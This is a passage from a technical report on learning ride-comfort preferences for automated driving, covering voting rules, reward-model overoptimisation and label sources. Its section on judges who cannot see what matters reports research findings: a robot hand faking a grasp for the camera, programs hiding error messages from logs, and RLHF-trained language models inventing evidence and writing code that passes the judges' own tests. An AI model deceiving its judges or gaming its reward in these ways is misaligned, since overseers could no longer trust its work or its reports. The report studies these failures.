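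At the best fit, each ride's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its observed win rate, because otherwise changing the ride's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the ride with the higher observed win rate must have the higher score. This proof assumes unlimited answers, pairs drawn at random and a separate score for every ride.

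Borda count can change the winner when someone adds a ride that nobody would choose. Let C be a slightly jerkier version of B. The 60% rank the rides A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Ride | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

With only A and B, A wins. Adding C makes B the winner, although every passenger thinks C is worse than B and nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The result helps the carsick passengers, but only by accident, since A would have won by more if C had been a jerkier version of A.

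This is awkward for tuning, because the search algorithm decides which rides to try and may produce many near-copies of one kind. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also gives voters an incentive to misreport their preferences. If slightly more than a third of A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's count falls below 0.60 and A wins.

They also prove that pooling is sometimes harmless. The pooled ranking matches the ranking by average score when each person's departures from the average behave like independent noise of the same kind for every option. That would be roughly true of passengers who differ in small, unsystematic ways, but not of passengers who disagree about a brisk ride and agree about a gentle one.

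One method detects such divisions by fitting a distribution of scores to each option instead of a single number. Suppose the brisk ride's scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 across passengers, while the gentle ride's have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The brisk ride has the higher mean, but its tenth percentile is −2.8, compared with −0.1 for the gentle ride, so an engineer who wants to protect the least comfortable passengers would choose the gentle one. In a test on chatbot data that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, the method detected the mixture without labels. The fitted distributions show that people disagree about a ride, but they don't identify which people dislike it.

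### Replies to the Borda result

Researchers have since argued about how much harm Borda count does. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the mathematics to Zermelo's work on the same model. They note that Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable over divisive ones. Critics call the results bland, but bland results may suit a shared car.

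Suppose each passenger's scores run from 0 to 1, and β is the logarithm of the odds that a passenger picks a ride scoring 1 over one scoring 0. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that the best ride's average score is at most β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)) times that of the Borda winner, or about 5.1 times when β is 5. Earlier work had proved only a limit that grows with the square of β. According to Halpern and colleagues, no rule that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a ratio lower than about half of β when β is large. These figures are for the worst possible group of passengers, and a typical group should lose much less.

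The proofs also assume a separate score for each option. According to Halpern and colleagues, Ge and colleagues showed that if the score is instead a weighted sum of features, the fit can rank one option above another even when every judge prefers the second. This can happen because a single set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and fitting the others well may require getting the unanimous one wrong.

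Majority preferences can also form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. If three passengers rank the rides A, B, C, then B, C, A, and then C, A, B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain as the number of judges grows. That result is for general preferences. If the rides differed only in how brisk they were, and each passenger liked a ride less the further it was from their favourite, an odd number of passengers could not produce a cycle. This guarantee does not extend to a planner with five weights, because its rides can differ in more than one way.

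One proposed solution is a *maximal lottery*, which chooses at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative beats the lottery on average. In this example, each ride would have a one-in-three chance. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) likewise argues that a single winner misrepresents a divided group. A lottery makes some sense for a chatbot that answers millions of strangers, but a carsick passenger is unlikely to think it fair to be given the brisk ride by chance.

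A better remedy is to record who gave each answer. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent group from one split between strong opposing preferences, but two per person can reveal the mixture of preferences under fairly mild conditions. A passenger in a tuning session makes about 30 comparisons, and an engineer who pools them without names loses the information about how passengers' preferences differ.

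### Personal or shared tuning

If she knows which passenger made each comparison, she can tune the car for each passenger separately. This removes the disagreement, but each of them has to sit through the trial rides. She can also combine a passenger's own estimate with the group average. Suppose passengers' ideal settings vary around the group average with a variance of 1, and an estimate from one passenger's own n comparisons has an error variance of 16/n. The personal estimate is then more accurate than the group average only after 16 comparisons. At that point, the midpoint between the two has an error variance of 0.5, half that of either alone. As the passenger makes more comparisons, the setting should move closer to the personal estimate.

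*Drive My Way* also combines shared and personal information, but it uses driving records instead of comparisons. It trains one model on 30 drivers and uses a questionnaire about each driver's background and habits to determine whose style the model follows. Sorting passengers into a few types takes even less effort, but people of the same type can disagree too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that regrouping voters doesn't by itself fix the faults of the voting rule.

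Personal tuning also fails when two people share the car. Suppose one ride scores 2 for both of them, and another scores 3 for one and 1 for the other. Averaging the scores gives both rides 2, but multiplying them, which favours equal outcomes, gives the first ride 4 and the second 3. Even if the engineer knew both passengers' scores exactly, she would still have to decide which rule is fair.

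## How a learned score fails when a system optimises it

A surrogate learned from a single passenger will be wrong about some rides even if every answer he gives matches his latent objective, because he can compare only a few dozen of the thousands of rides that the planner could produce. A search for the best settings selects rides with high scores, and a ride can score highly either because it is good or because the surrogate greatly overrates it. The search therefore tends to select overrated rides, even if the surrogate underrates about as many rides as it overrates.

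### The winner's error

Suppose 100 unrelated options each have a true quality drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the learned score adds an independent standard normal error to each. On average, the option with the highest score will score about 3.5, but its true quality will be only about 1.8. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51. Each score is the sum of two independent draws, so its standard deviation is √2, and the top score averages 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. Quality and error vary equally, so on average half of the top score is error.

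Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When quality and error both average zero,

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

In this case, the chosen option is worth less than its score, but searching more options still helps. The highest-scoring of 10,000 options would have a score of 5.4 and a true value of 2.7.

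The formula assumes that the errors are normal or confined to a small range. Heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous, are worse. Suppose an option scores 8. If both quality and error are normal, a quality of 4 with an error of 4 is nearly nine million times as likely as a quality of 0 with an error of 8, because two moderately large values are more likely than one extreme value. If quality stays normal but the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed curve, the quality of 0 with the error of 8 is about 780 times as likely as the quality of 4 with the error of 4, so a very high score is mostly a sign of a very large error.

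Searching harder can make the result worse. Suppose the learned score is exact for 99% of options, but its errors on the other 1% are so large and variable that the option with the largest error always gets the highest score. That option's true quality is zero on average, because the error is unrelated to quality.

| Options searched | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 25 | 1.5 |
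| 100 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.0 |

With 10 options, there is a 90% chance that none has a faulty score, but with 1,000, at least one almost certainly does. An engineer who tried only 10 and 25 options would conclude that searching more options helps.

### Overoptimisation in language models

Researchers call this decline *overoptimisation*. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it carefully, using language models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in sufficient numbers, so they treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth. That model made 100,000 comparisons between pieces of text, and they used up to 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models. They then optimised text against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one.

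They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes to earn higher scores. The team measured how far the choice of answers had moved from the original model's using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of that divergence, the true score followed

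best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. Both curves rise, peak and fall. With best-of-n, the peak comes at d = α/2β, and the whole gain has gone at twice that distance. If the peak came at the best of 32 answers, for example, the gain would disappear at about the best of 60,000. The team chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the true scores.

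The same pattern has since appeared even in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to several of these methods, using GPT-4 as the judge.

Newer work asks how hard one should optimise with a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as a choice among unrelated options with normally distributed quality. M comparisons can involve at most 2M options, and the comparisons reveal nothing about the rest. In the simplest case, where every option is always available, no method can therefore gain more on average than

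σ × √(2 ln(1 + 2M)),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality. With 49 comparisons the ceiling is 3.0σ, and with 4,900 it is 4.3σ, so a hundred times as many comparisons raise it by only 41%. The model also implies that the KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of M. For best-of-n, this means that ten times as many comparisons justify choosing among roughly ten times as many candidates.

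The team tested the prediction with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The best achievable true score grew roughly with √(ln M), as predicted. Plain ln M fitted almost as well, and slightly better in the noisy tests with the smallest reward model, so the exact formula remains uncertain. The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is strong, but it comes from a model's judgements of text rather than from people's judgements.

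The simplest remedy is to optimise less. Many developers reduce the score during training by a penalty for KL divergence. Gao and colleagues left this penalty out of most of their experiments, but in a separate test it had the same effect on the true score as stopping early. Stopping early requires knowing roughly where the true score peaks, which developers can't tell from the learned score because it keeps rising.

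A second remedy is to trust uncertain scores less. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1. Option A scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and option B scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25. By the formula, A's expected quality is 1.5 and B's is 2.0, so B is the better choice. A Gaussian process makes this adjustment automatically if its assumptions are right. Other methods subtract an extra penalty for uncertainty, or train several reward models and give less weight to scores that differ between them. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that such methods reduce the damage, but according to the title of one paper they cite, combining reward models does not eliminate it. Models trained on the same comparisons can make the same mistake, which comparing their scores won't reveal.

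The engineer should apply this caution to any setting she adopts without a trial ride. When she chooses trial rides, she should still follow the rules that favour uncertain settings, because a passenger will correct an overrated setting by disliking the ride.

### A score of the wrong form

More comparisons and more caution won't help if no choice of weights can represent what the passenger wants. Mo and colleagues tested this with Zoey, a simulated passenger with a sickness threshold. Her score is the car's speed divided by 25 m/s until her sickness reaches 1 on the MISC scale, when the score drops to −1,000 or lower. Alice, who cares only about speed, and Bob, who trades speed against acceleration and sickness, have no such threshold.

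The researchers gave each passenger low, medium or high susceptibility to motion sickness, which made nine scenarios. In each scenario, the algorithm learned one weight each for speed, acceleration and sickness from 256 simulated motorway drives of up to a minute. A program compared drives by the passenger's average score. The researchers then tested the starting and final weights on the same four new drives.

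| Average score, before → after | Low susceptibility | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 17.34 → 18.82 | 19.82 → 20.07 | 17.94 → 19.84 |
| Bob | 15.43 → 15.49 | 15.85 → 15.10 | 13.78 → 14.09 |
| Zoey | 0.69 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.75 → −33.25 |

The average improved in seven of the nine scenarios, though some gains were tiny. In two of Alice's scenarios, only one of the four drives improved, but by enough to raise the average.

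Zoey's failure came from one drive. Her sickness peaked at 1.08 and stayed at or above the threshold for 7.75 seconds, which lowered her average for that drive to −135. The planner drove slightly faster than before tuning, but in the other three drives her sickness stayed below the threshold, never exceeding 0.87.

The researchers had made the planner's penalty for sickness rise steeply between 0.75 and 1. But with the weights the planner learned for Zoey at high susceptibility, going from 0.75 to 1 adds about the same penalty as driving at 18 m/s instead of 25. That difference in speed changes Zoey's own score by about a quarter of a point, while crossing the threshold lowers it by more than 1,000. The comparisons could not convey how much worse crossing the threshold is, because a drive that crosses it loses to one that doesn't, as it would if it were only slightly worse.

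The remedy is to make the threshold a constraint, so that no amount of speed can compensate for crossing it. But someone first has to discover that the threshold exists. Asking separately whether each ride was acceptable, as *C-GLISp* does, would help, because knowing that one ride was worse than another doesn't show whether it was unacceptable.

### Rewarding the wrong cause

Zoey's weights were also odd because acceleration, which doesn't appear in her formula, received 0.33 at high susceptibility, while sickness received 0.06. Acceleration helps cause sickness, so rides with more of one tend to have more of the other, and the comparisons did little to separate them. When the researchers removed acceleration from the planner's cost and repeated the learning, Zoey never crossed the threshold in 12 test drives. She crossed it once with all three weights and twice without the weight on sickness.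 These counts are too small to show which version is best.

A score that gives credit to the wrong feature can predict comparisons very well and still produce terrible behaviour. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with three simulated robots. One moved its arm to a target, one fed a person with a spoon, and one scratched an itch on a person's arm. A program that knew the true score answered 52,326 comparisons for each task. The researchers trained a neural network on the answers, then trained each robot to maximise the network's score.

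| Task | Network's accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate with the learned score | Success rate with the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower value of the spoon's position minus the mouth's position, instead of a smaller distance between them. Both values fall as the spoon approaches the mouth, but once the spoon passes it, the difference becomes negative and the score keeps improving. The robot therefore scored higher by moving the spoon towards the back of the person's head than by feeding them. The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin, because fast movement was slightly correlated with success in the examples.

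Cross-validation can't detect when a learned score will fail under optimisation, because it tests the score only on rides like those already tried, while an optimiser searches for rides that score higher. In some robot tests, noisy judgements made the robots' behaviour much worse even though the scoring network's accuracy stayed high.

Some researchers call the problem *reward confusion*. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates it to a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end, so a program may learn to run right rather than to get the coin. Gao and colleagues think something similar caused most of the decline in their experiments. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps.

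The natural remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the new behaviour. Suppose that in every ride so far, gentle braking went with low speed. The passenger likes gentle braking, but the surrogate gives high scores to low speed instead, so optimising it produces a ride at walking pace. He hates that ride, and this one answer is enough to separate the effect of low speed from that of gentle braking.

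Gao and colleagues estimate that in reinforcement learning, if a developer collects new comparisons and retrains the reward model in k rounds over the same total distance d, the final true score rises by β·d·ln k. Each doubling of k therefore adds the same amount. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, an assumption they did not test. It also leaves out the ordinary selection of errors from the first example, which new rounds don't reduce in their formula.

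Tien and colleagues also tried penalising behaviour unlike the training examples, but the robot learned to exploit the combined score and performed even worse. The researchers suspect that a better-designed penalty could work. Removing irrelevant features from the network's inputs helped in some tasks, but someone has to know which features are irrelevant. It would not have helped in the feeding task, because the spoon's position was relevant but the network had learned to score it wrongly.

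### Judges who cannot see what matters

In 2017, researchers used people's comparisons of video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes how the hand instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People answered sensibly given what they could see, so a learned score could match their answers perfectly and still be wrong. More clips from the same camera would only have reinforced the mistake.

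*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a general model. In the model, a judge who sees only part of what happened averages the scores of everything that might have happened, weighted by how likely he thinks each possibility is. A standard algorithm assumes he saw everything, so it learns this average and optimises how good the behaviour looks to him.

They prove that, when what the judge sees depends only on what happened, this can go wrong in two ways. If the behaviour that looks best isn't actually the best, and the best behaviour doesn't look best, then the system must do at least one of the following compared with the best behaviour:

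- *deceptive inflation*, where the judge overrates it more;
- *overjustification*, where he underrates it less, but the system has sacrificed real quality to achieve this.

Training can teach a program to cater to a judge's mistaken assumptions without any intention to deceive. In one simulation, a program installs software and a judge reads the log. The program can hide error messages, and if the judge tends to assume that a log without errors means nothing went wrong, training rewards hiding them. In another, the judge is too suspicious of short logs, so the program learns to produce long, tedious ones to prove that it did the work. Both simulations were deliberately simple and used a program as the judge.

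The evidence with real people comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to earn high scores from a reward model fitted to people's judgements. The team applied it to language models that answered questions about long passages or wrote short programs. They rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, similar to the checks that people had made in a pilot study. They then paid 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Judges earned bonuses for judging correctly.

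Training barely improved correctness, but the judges approved the results 6 to 14 percentage points more often. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers the judges accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, the share rose by 18 points. The trained models had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers, and to write faulty programs that passed the judges' own tests.

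The time limits matter, because people with unlimited time had established the correct answers to the passage questions. The models were also small by today's standards. Still, the judges were motivated and often experienced, and nobody had set out to mislead them. A technique that was almost perfect at detecting deliberately planted faults did no better than chance on these unintended ones. Lang and colleagues point to a similar sign in a commercial product. In its 2024 report on o1, OpenAI describes the model as sometimes knowingly giving incorrect information or leaving out something important.

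Passengers are harder to mislead about comfort than about safety, which they also want. A ride that feels comfortable is comfortable, at least until any delayed sickness begins, but passengers can feel safe when they are not.

In a hypothetical case, a car is travelling at 25 m/s, 40 metres behind another, when the car ahead suddenly slows to 20 m/s. With settings A, the planner never lets the gap fall below 30 metres, so it must lose the 5 m/s difference in speed while the gap closes by 10 metres, which takes braking of 5²/(2 × 10) = 1.25 m/s². With settings B, it lets the gap shrink to 10 metres and brakes at only 0.42 m/s², about a third as hard, so the ride feels gentler. But at 20 m/s the car covers those 10 metres in half a second, so if the car ahead makes an emergency stop, the planner has only that long to start braking just as hard, compared with 1.5 seconds under settings A.

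Suppose the passenger is reading and doesn't see the gap. He would score B at 8 for smoothness and A at 6, and subtract 10 for an unsafe gap. He thinks there is a 10% chance that such a smooth ride involved an unsafe gap, so he values B at 7 and prefers it to A. If B's gap is in fact unsafe, its true value is −2. Experience is unlikely to correct him. If B caused a crash once in 10,000 rides, a passenger who took 60 rides would have a 99.4% chance of never being in a crash.

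A passenger who watches the road may well notice the gap, as many did in the Delft interviews. If he is very nervous, the planner might fail in the opposite way by learning to brake early and visibly for cars far ahead, which lengthens the trip without making it safer. Whether this is a waste depends on how much he values the reassurance.

Giving judges more information may not be enough to fix this. The engineer could show the passenger the gap on a screen, but the passenger would also have to know how long a car takes to stop, and some people who see a 10-metre gap at that speed will still think it is fine. Wen's judges were misled even though they had the full passage in front of them.

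The algorithm could instead account for what the judge can't see. In four small tests by Lang and colleagues, it found the best behaviour in three when it was given the judge's exact beliefs, and in none when it treated him as seeing everything. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the judge's answers contained too little information to identify his true score. An engineer also won't know exactly what passengers believe about gaps they haven't looked at.

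### Keeping safety out of the score

The car can measure following distance, unlike the quality of a grasp or an essay answer, so the engineer doesn't need the passenger's opinion on whether 10 metres is enough. She can require a minimum gap and let the passenger choose among the rides that meet it. If the gap were only one term in a weighted sum, a smooth enough ride could offset a dangerously short gap.

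To separate safety from preference, Mo and colleagues fix the planner's weight on collision risk at half of the total, so learning changes only how the other half is divided. The planner can still trade collision risk against the other terms. Its penalty for collision risk starts to rise when a collision is less than 5 seconds away at current speeds, but with the final weights for Alice at high susceptibility, the shortest time to collision in each drive averaged 1.6 seconds.

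The second protection is a supervisor, a separate program that checks the planned path for the next 1.5 seconds. If the path leaves the road or comes too close to another vehicle, the supervisor looks for a safer command in a fixed list and uses that instead. It replaced the planner's command in 1.6% of steps during learning. In the final tests it intervened most often for Alice, the passenger who cared only about speed, reaching 4.3% of steps at high susceptibility.

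There were no collisions in 3,492 simulated drives. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since it is statistically compatible with a collision rate as high as one in about 1,160 drives, or one every 19 hours of driving. On 49 steps, the supervisor found no safe command and chose the one that would delay the problem longest.

The safety system also produced some very uncomfortable driving. The car exceeded its motion limits on 106 steps. The supervisor caused 16 of these violations, and the planner's emergency fallback, which takes over when the planner finds no solution, caused the other 90. Sideways acceleration peaked at 11.7 m/s², against a limit of 2.2 m/s². The researchers say both mechanisms need to respect the same limits before they are used in a real car.

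A constraint protects only against failures its designer anticipated. Time to collision is infinite when two cars travel at the same speed, so this planner would apply no collision penalty to a car that settled 10 metres behind another on the motorway. The supervisor would not intervene either, as long as it predicted that the car ahead would keep a steady speed. The planner would need a separate rule about following distance to protect the passenger in the hypothetical example.

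### Five settings and a large network

Tuning five settings is less prone to these failures than training a large network, mainly because the passenger tries the final settings before they are chosen. GLISp uses the surrogate only to propose rides, and the final choice is the ride that won its comparisons. If the surrogate overrates a combination of settings, the passenger has one bad ride and his comparison corrects the surrogate. By contrast, a language model in training produces huge numbers of answers that only the reward model scores.

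With only five settings, there are also fewer ways to be wrong. A planner with hard limits can't hide errors or fold its arm and spin, whatever its weights. Forty-nine comparisons would also be too few to train a large network. The reward models of Gao and colleagues did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Having a small number of combinations gives only limited protection against errors in the learned score. With ten values for each setting, there are 100,000 combinations, and picking the one with the highest learned score applies more optimisation, measured by KL divergence, than the largest best-of-n test by Gao's team. If the combinations were unrelated, with standard normal qualities and errors as in the first example, the winner's error would average about 3.1. Similar settings give similar rides, so each setting may have only three distinct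 levels, which would make 243 different rides. The winner's error would then still average about 2.0.

The planner is also a powerful optimiser. The engineer chooses only a few weights (Zoey's planner had three learned ones), but the planner uses them to search for the best-scoring path several times a second. If the formula doesn't account for something, such as a steady short gap, the planner can use that omission to score better on every trip.

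The engineer also loses the protection of having the passenger try the result if she stops asking him. She might use the finished surrogate to choose settings for other roads, as De Witte's team used theirs to tune the robot without the expert. She might also use it as a reward for training a network that drives the car. In both cases, the score was fitted to a few dozen rides, and the system would be optimising it in situations that the passenger never experienced.

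## Rules, emotion readings and AI models in place of the passenger

Training a driving network on comparisons takes far more comparisons than passengers can give. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared two possible paths in each of about 103,000 recorded traffic scenes. If each passenger made 30 comparisons in a session, going through the scenes once would take more than 3,400 passengers. Most of the paths have also never been driven, so nobody has felt them. Researchers therefore use something else to pick the better path, such as a written rule, an AI model or a reading of the passenger's emotions.

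### Training a driving model on pairs

These networks are mostly *end-to-end* models, which take in camera images and other sensor data and produce the car's path for the next few seconds. They first learn to imitate recorded human driving, and are penalised for distance from the human path. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that two paths can be equally far from the human one even though one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates needlessly. Comparing the two paths with each other can capture this difference.

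After imitation, the network assigns a probability to each path it might take. For preference training, researchers sample several paths for a scene, label one as better than another, and adjust the network so that the better path becomes more probable relative to the worse one. The usual method is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023. If w is the preferred path and l the rejected one, DPO minimises

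loss = −log σ( β·log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β·log[π(l)/π_ref(l)] ).

Here π is the probability that the network being trained assigns to a path, and π_ref is the probability assigned by a frozen copy made before preference training. The logistic function σ comes from the Bradley–Terry model, and β controls how closely the network stays to the frozen copy.

The loss is the Bradley–Terry model with β·log(π/π_ref) as the score. To see why, suppose each path y has a latent score u(y), and we want the network that maximizes the average score minus β times its KL divergence from the frozen copy. That network gives each path a probability π(y) proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(u(y)/β). Taking logarithms gives u(y) = β·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a constant, which cancels when we subtract one path's score from another's. The network therefore serves as its own surrogate, with no separate reward model to train.

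When training starts, π equals π_ref, so the model gives each label a probability of 50%. To raise this to 90%, training has to multiply the odds of w against l by 9^(1/β). That is a factor of 9 with β = 1, but about 3.5 billion with β = 0.1, the value Shang's team used. A small β therefore lets the network move much further from what it learned by imitation.

The loss depends only on how probable the preferred path is relative to the rejected one. It can therefore fall even as the network becomes less likely to take the preferred path, for example when that path's probability halves and the rejected path's drops to a quarter of what it was. To limit this drift, Shang's team add a penalty for KL divergence and keep the earlier training objective alongside DPO.

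### Labels from written rules

*STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule to decide which of two pieces of driving is more aggressive. The rule's score rises with speed and with pressure on the accelerator. If another vehicle is within 20 metres, the score also rises as the gap shrinks and as the car strays from its lane. A network learns a "style value" from these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, without DPO. The driver then sets how aggressively the car drives by choosing a value between −1 and 1 with a slider.

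Liu's team say the rule takes fewer resources than human comparisons and performs similarly, but they report no test against human comparisons. To check whether the system reproduces a human driving style, they used the network to assign style values to recorded human drives, then used the same network to score the system's imitations. The two sets of values could therefore match even if the rule misjudged aggressiveness. They also measured safety. Over 20 simulated scenarios, the system completed 92% of the distance on average, compared with 51% for a plain imitation method, but no passengers rated the rides. They acknowledge that the same slider position may produce full acceleration from a standstill in one place and a slow turn at a junction in another, so the driver may have to keep adjusting it.

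The rule in *DriveDPO* is mainly about safety. It comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded traffic, and gives each path the score

no collision × stays on the road × (5·progress + 5·time to collision + 2·comfort) / 12,

where every term lies between 0 and 1. Shang's team multiply this score by the path's similarity to what the human driver did, raised to the power 0.1. The preferred path is the one with the highest product among 1,024 samples. The rejected path is the one closest to the human's among those with a safety score below 0.3, so the network learns to avoid paths that look human but are dangerous.

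DPO raised the average NAVSIM score from 88.8 to 90.0 out of 100. The labels came from this same score, and the team don't report having people check them. They acknowledge that a fixed weighted score can't capture every risk.

The comfort term had almost no influence. A path that fails on comfort loses 2/12 of the score, which it can make up by scoring 0.4 higher on progress. Hardly any path fails, and every method in the team's comparison scored at least 99.8% for comfort, including a simple network that received no camera images and left the drivable area in nearly a quarter of the scenes. On a second benchmark, Bench2Drive, which tests driving in simulation, the team's network had the highest overall driving score of the five methods compared but a comfort score of 27, while two older methods scored 44 and 46. The team did not report Bench2Drive results without DPO, so something other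 than DPO may have caused the low comfort score.

### Labels from an AI model

Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), in *VL-DPO*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro choose the best of 12 candidate paths for each scene. Gemini is a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. It received camera images from the last few seconds, the car's speed and route, and the candidate paths drawn on a map. They prompted Gemini to consider the objects in the scene and the risks those objects posed before choosing. Pairing the chosen path with each of the other 11 gave 11 comparisons per scene.

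This team did compare the labels with human judgements. People had rated three paths in each scene from 0 to 10, and a new path gets its score from the rated path it matches. Gemini's choices averaged 7.30, less than 1% above the 7.23 average for the paths to which the network gave the highest probability. The researchers point out that any path close enough to a rated one gets the same score, which hides small improvements. They also note that Gemini's choices were on average 8% closer to the path people rated highest. They do not report how often Gemini and a person would choose the same path.

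They then trained the network in several ways and tested it on 479 other scenes:

| Training | Human rating score | Average distance from the top-rated path |
|---|---|---|
| none beyond the original imitation | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Gemini's pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| imitating people's top-rated paths | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| the same, then people's pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| the same, then Gemini's pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

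Most of the improvement came from imitating the paths that people had rated highest. Gemini's pairs then added more to the rating than people's pairs did, but Gemini supplied 11 pairs per scene and people only 3, so a fairer test would use the same number of each. The raters also judged paths in recorded scenes without feeling the motion, and a single rating doesn't separate comfort from safety or progress.

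*Drive My Way* uses GPT-5 to interpret a passenger's instructions. Given "I'm tired", for example, GPT-5 proposes weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, and limits on steering and acceleration. Experts then review these numbers. Training compares groups of actions rather than using DPO. For each situation, the network samples four actions, and training makes those with a higher reward than the group's average more probable. The comfort part of the reward is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within the limits and 0 otherwise, so a ride just inside the limits gets the same comfort reward as a perfectly smooth one.

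Conservative instructions gave a Bench2Drive comfort score of 35, compared with 22 for aggressive ones, so the instructions changed the driving. Ten evaluators also rated how closely the simulated drives resembled each driver's own driving, and the average ratings for four drivers were between 7.8 and 8.7 out of 10. But nobody tested whether a tired person likes the ride that GPT-5's numbers produce.

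### Readings of the passenger's emotions

An emotion reading at least comes from the passenger and doesn't interrupt the ride with questions. *Visceral Machines* (2018) recorded drivers' pulses in a simulator, trained a network to predict the pulse signal from the view ahead, and used the prediction as part of a simulated car's reward. *E3AD* (2025) inferred emotion from what people say. When 217 people ranked video clips from five systems on criteria that included comfort, E3AD had the highest average on most of the criteria. Mo and colleagues also derive comparisons from emotion signals, but they use formulas to calculate those signals for invented passengers.

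van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, compared emotion readings with passengers' own ratings. They put 32 people in a moving simulator and had them turn a knob from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable) while the car took a bend and stopped at a sign. The car drove either calmly or dynamically, and in some rides a pedestrian crossed in front of it.

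The researchers analysed faces only in the least comfortable condition, the dynamic ride with the pedestrian. Of the 24 people whose faces they could analyse, 15 showed no detectable reaction. Eight of the other nine looked happy at some point, four looked surprised, and fear was never the dominant expression. The software is known to be weak at recognising fear, but the researchers also watched the recordings and found no visible reactions it had missed. If a training system had treated smiles as approval, it would have counted the least comfortable ride as a good one. The readings were even less useful when the ride was repeated, because only one person reacted as strongly the second time, although the knob ratings stayed fairly consistent.

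Skin conductance did better. A network using skin conductance predicted the knob rating to within 1 or 2 points 56% of the time, compared with 63% using the car's acceleration and 65% using both. The comparison is biased towards acceleration because everyone experienced the same few recorded drives, so the network could learn the average rating at each moment and do well even on people who were not in its training data. Skin conductance varies between people, so it can provide information about the individual, but it also changes with workload and motion sickness. An engineer could use it to find the moments when a passenger reacted, then ask the passenger about them.

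### When the label comes from a formula

The main objection to a rule is that it brings back the written standard that comparisons were meant to avoid. If a program labels every pair by a formula, a network can at best learn the formula's ranking of comfort. The engineer could have used the formula directly and kept the size of each difference, which a comparison does not record.

Training on such labels is still useful if the rule behind them is right. Calculating the NAVSIM score requires the exact position of every vehicle and lane, which the researchers have for recorded scenes but a car on the road does not. A network trained on the labels learns to partly reproduce the rule's scores from sensor data alone. For comfort, though, there may be no such rule. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no established comfort standard suitable for a driving reward,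 and listed nine publications that left comfort out.

Rules also don't account for the reason for a movement. In van Elburg's simulator, the drop in comfort during the dynamic ride was twice as large with the pedestrian, although the car braked and cornered identically, so a rule based on acceleration would give both rides the same score. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with an extended version of the NAVSIM score, which penalises a path for being more than half a metre from the middle of the lane for over two seconds, even if the driver is passing a stopped vehicle. Trained human drivers scored only 0.87 to 0.90 out of 1 for lane keeping.

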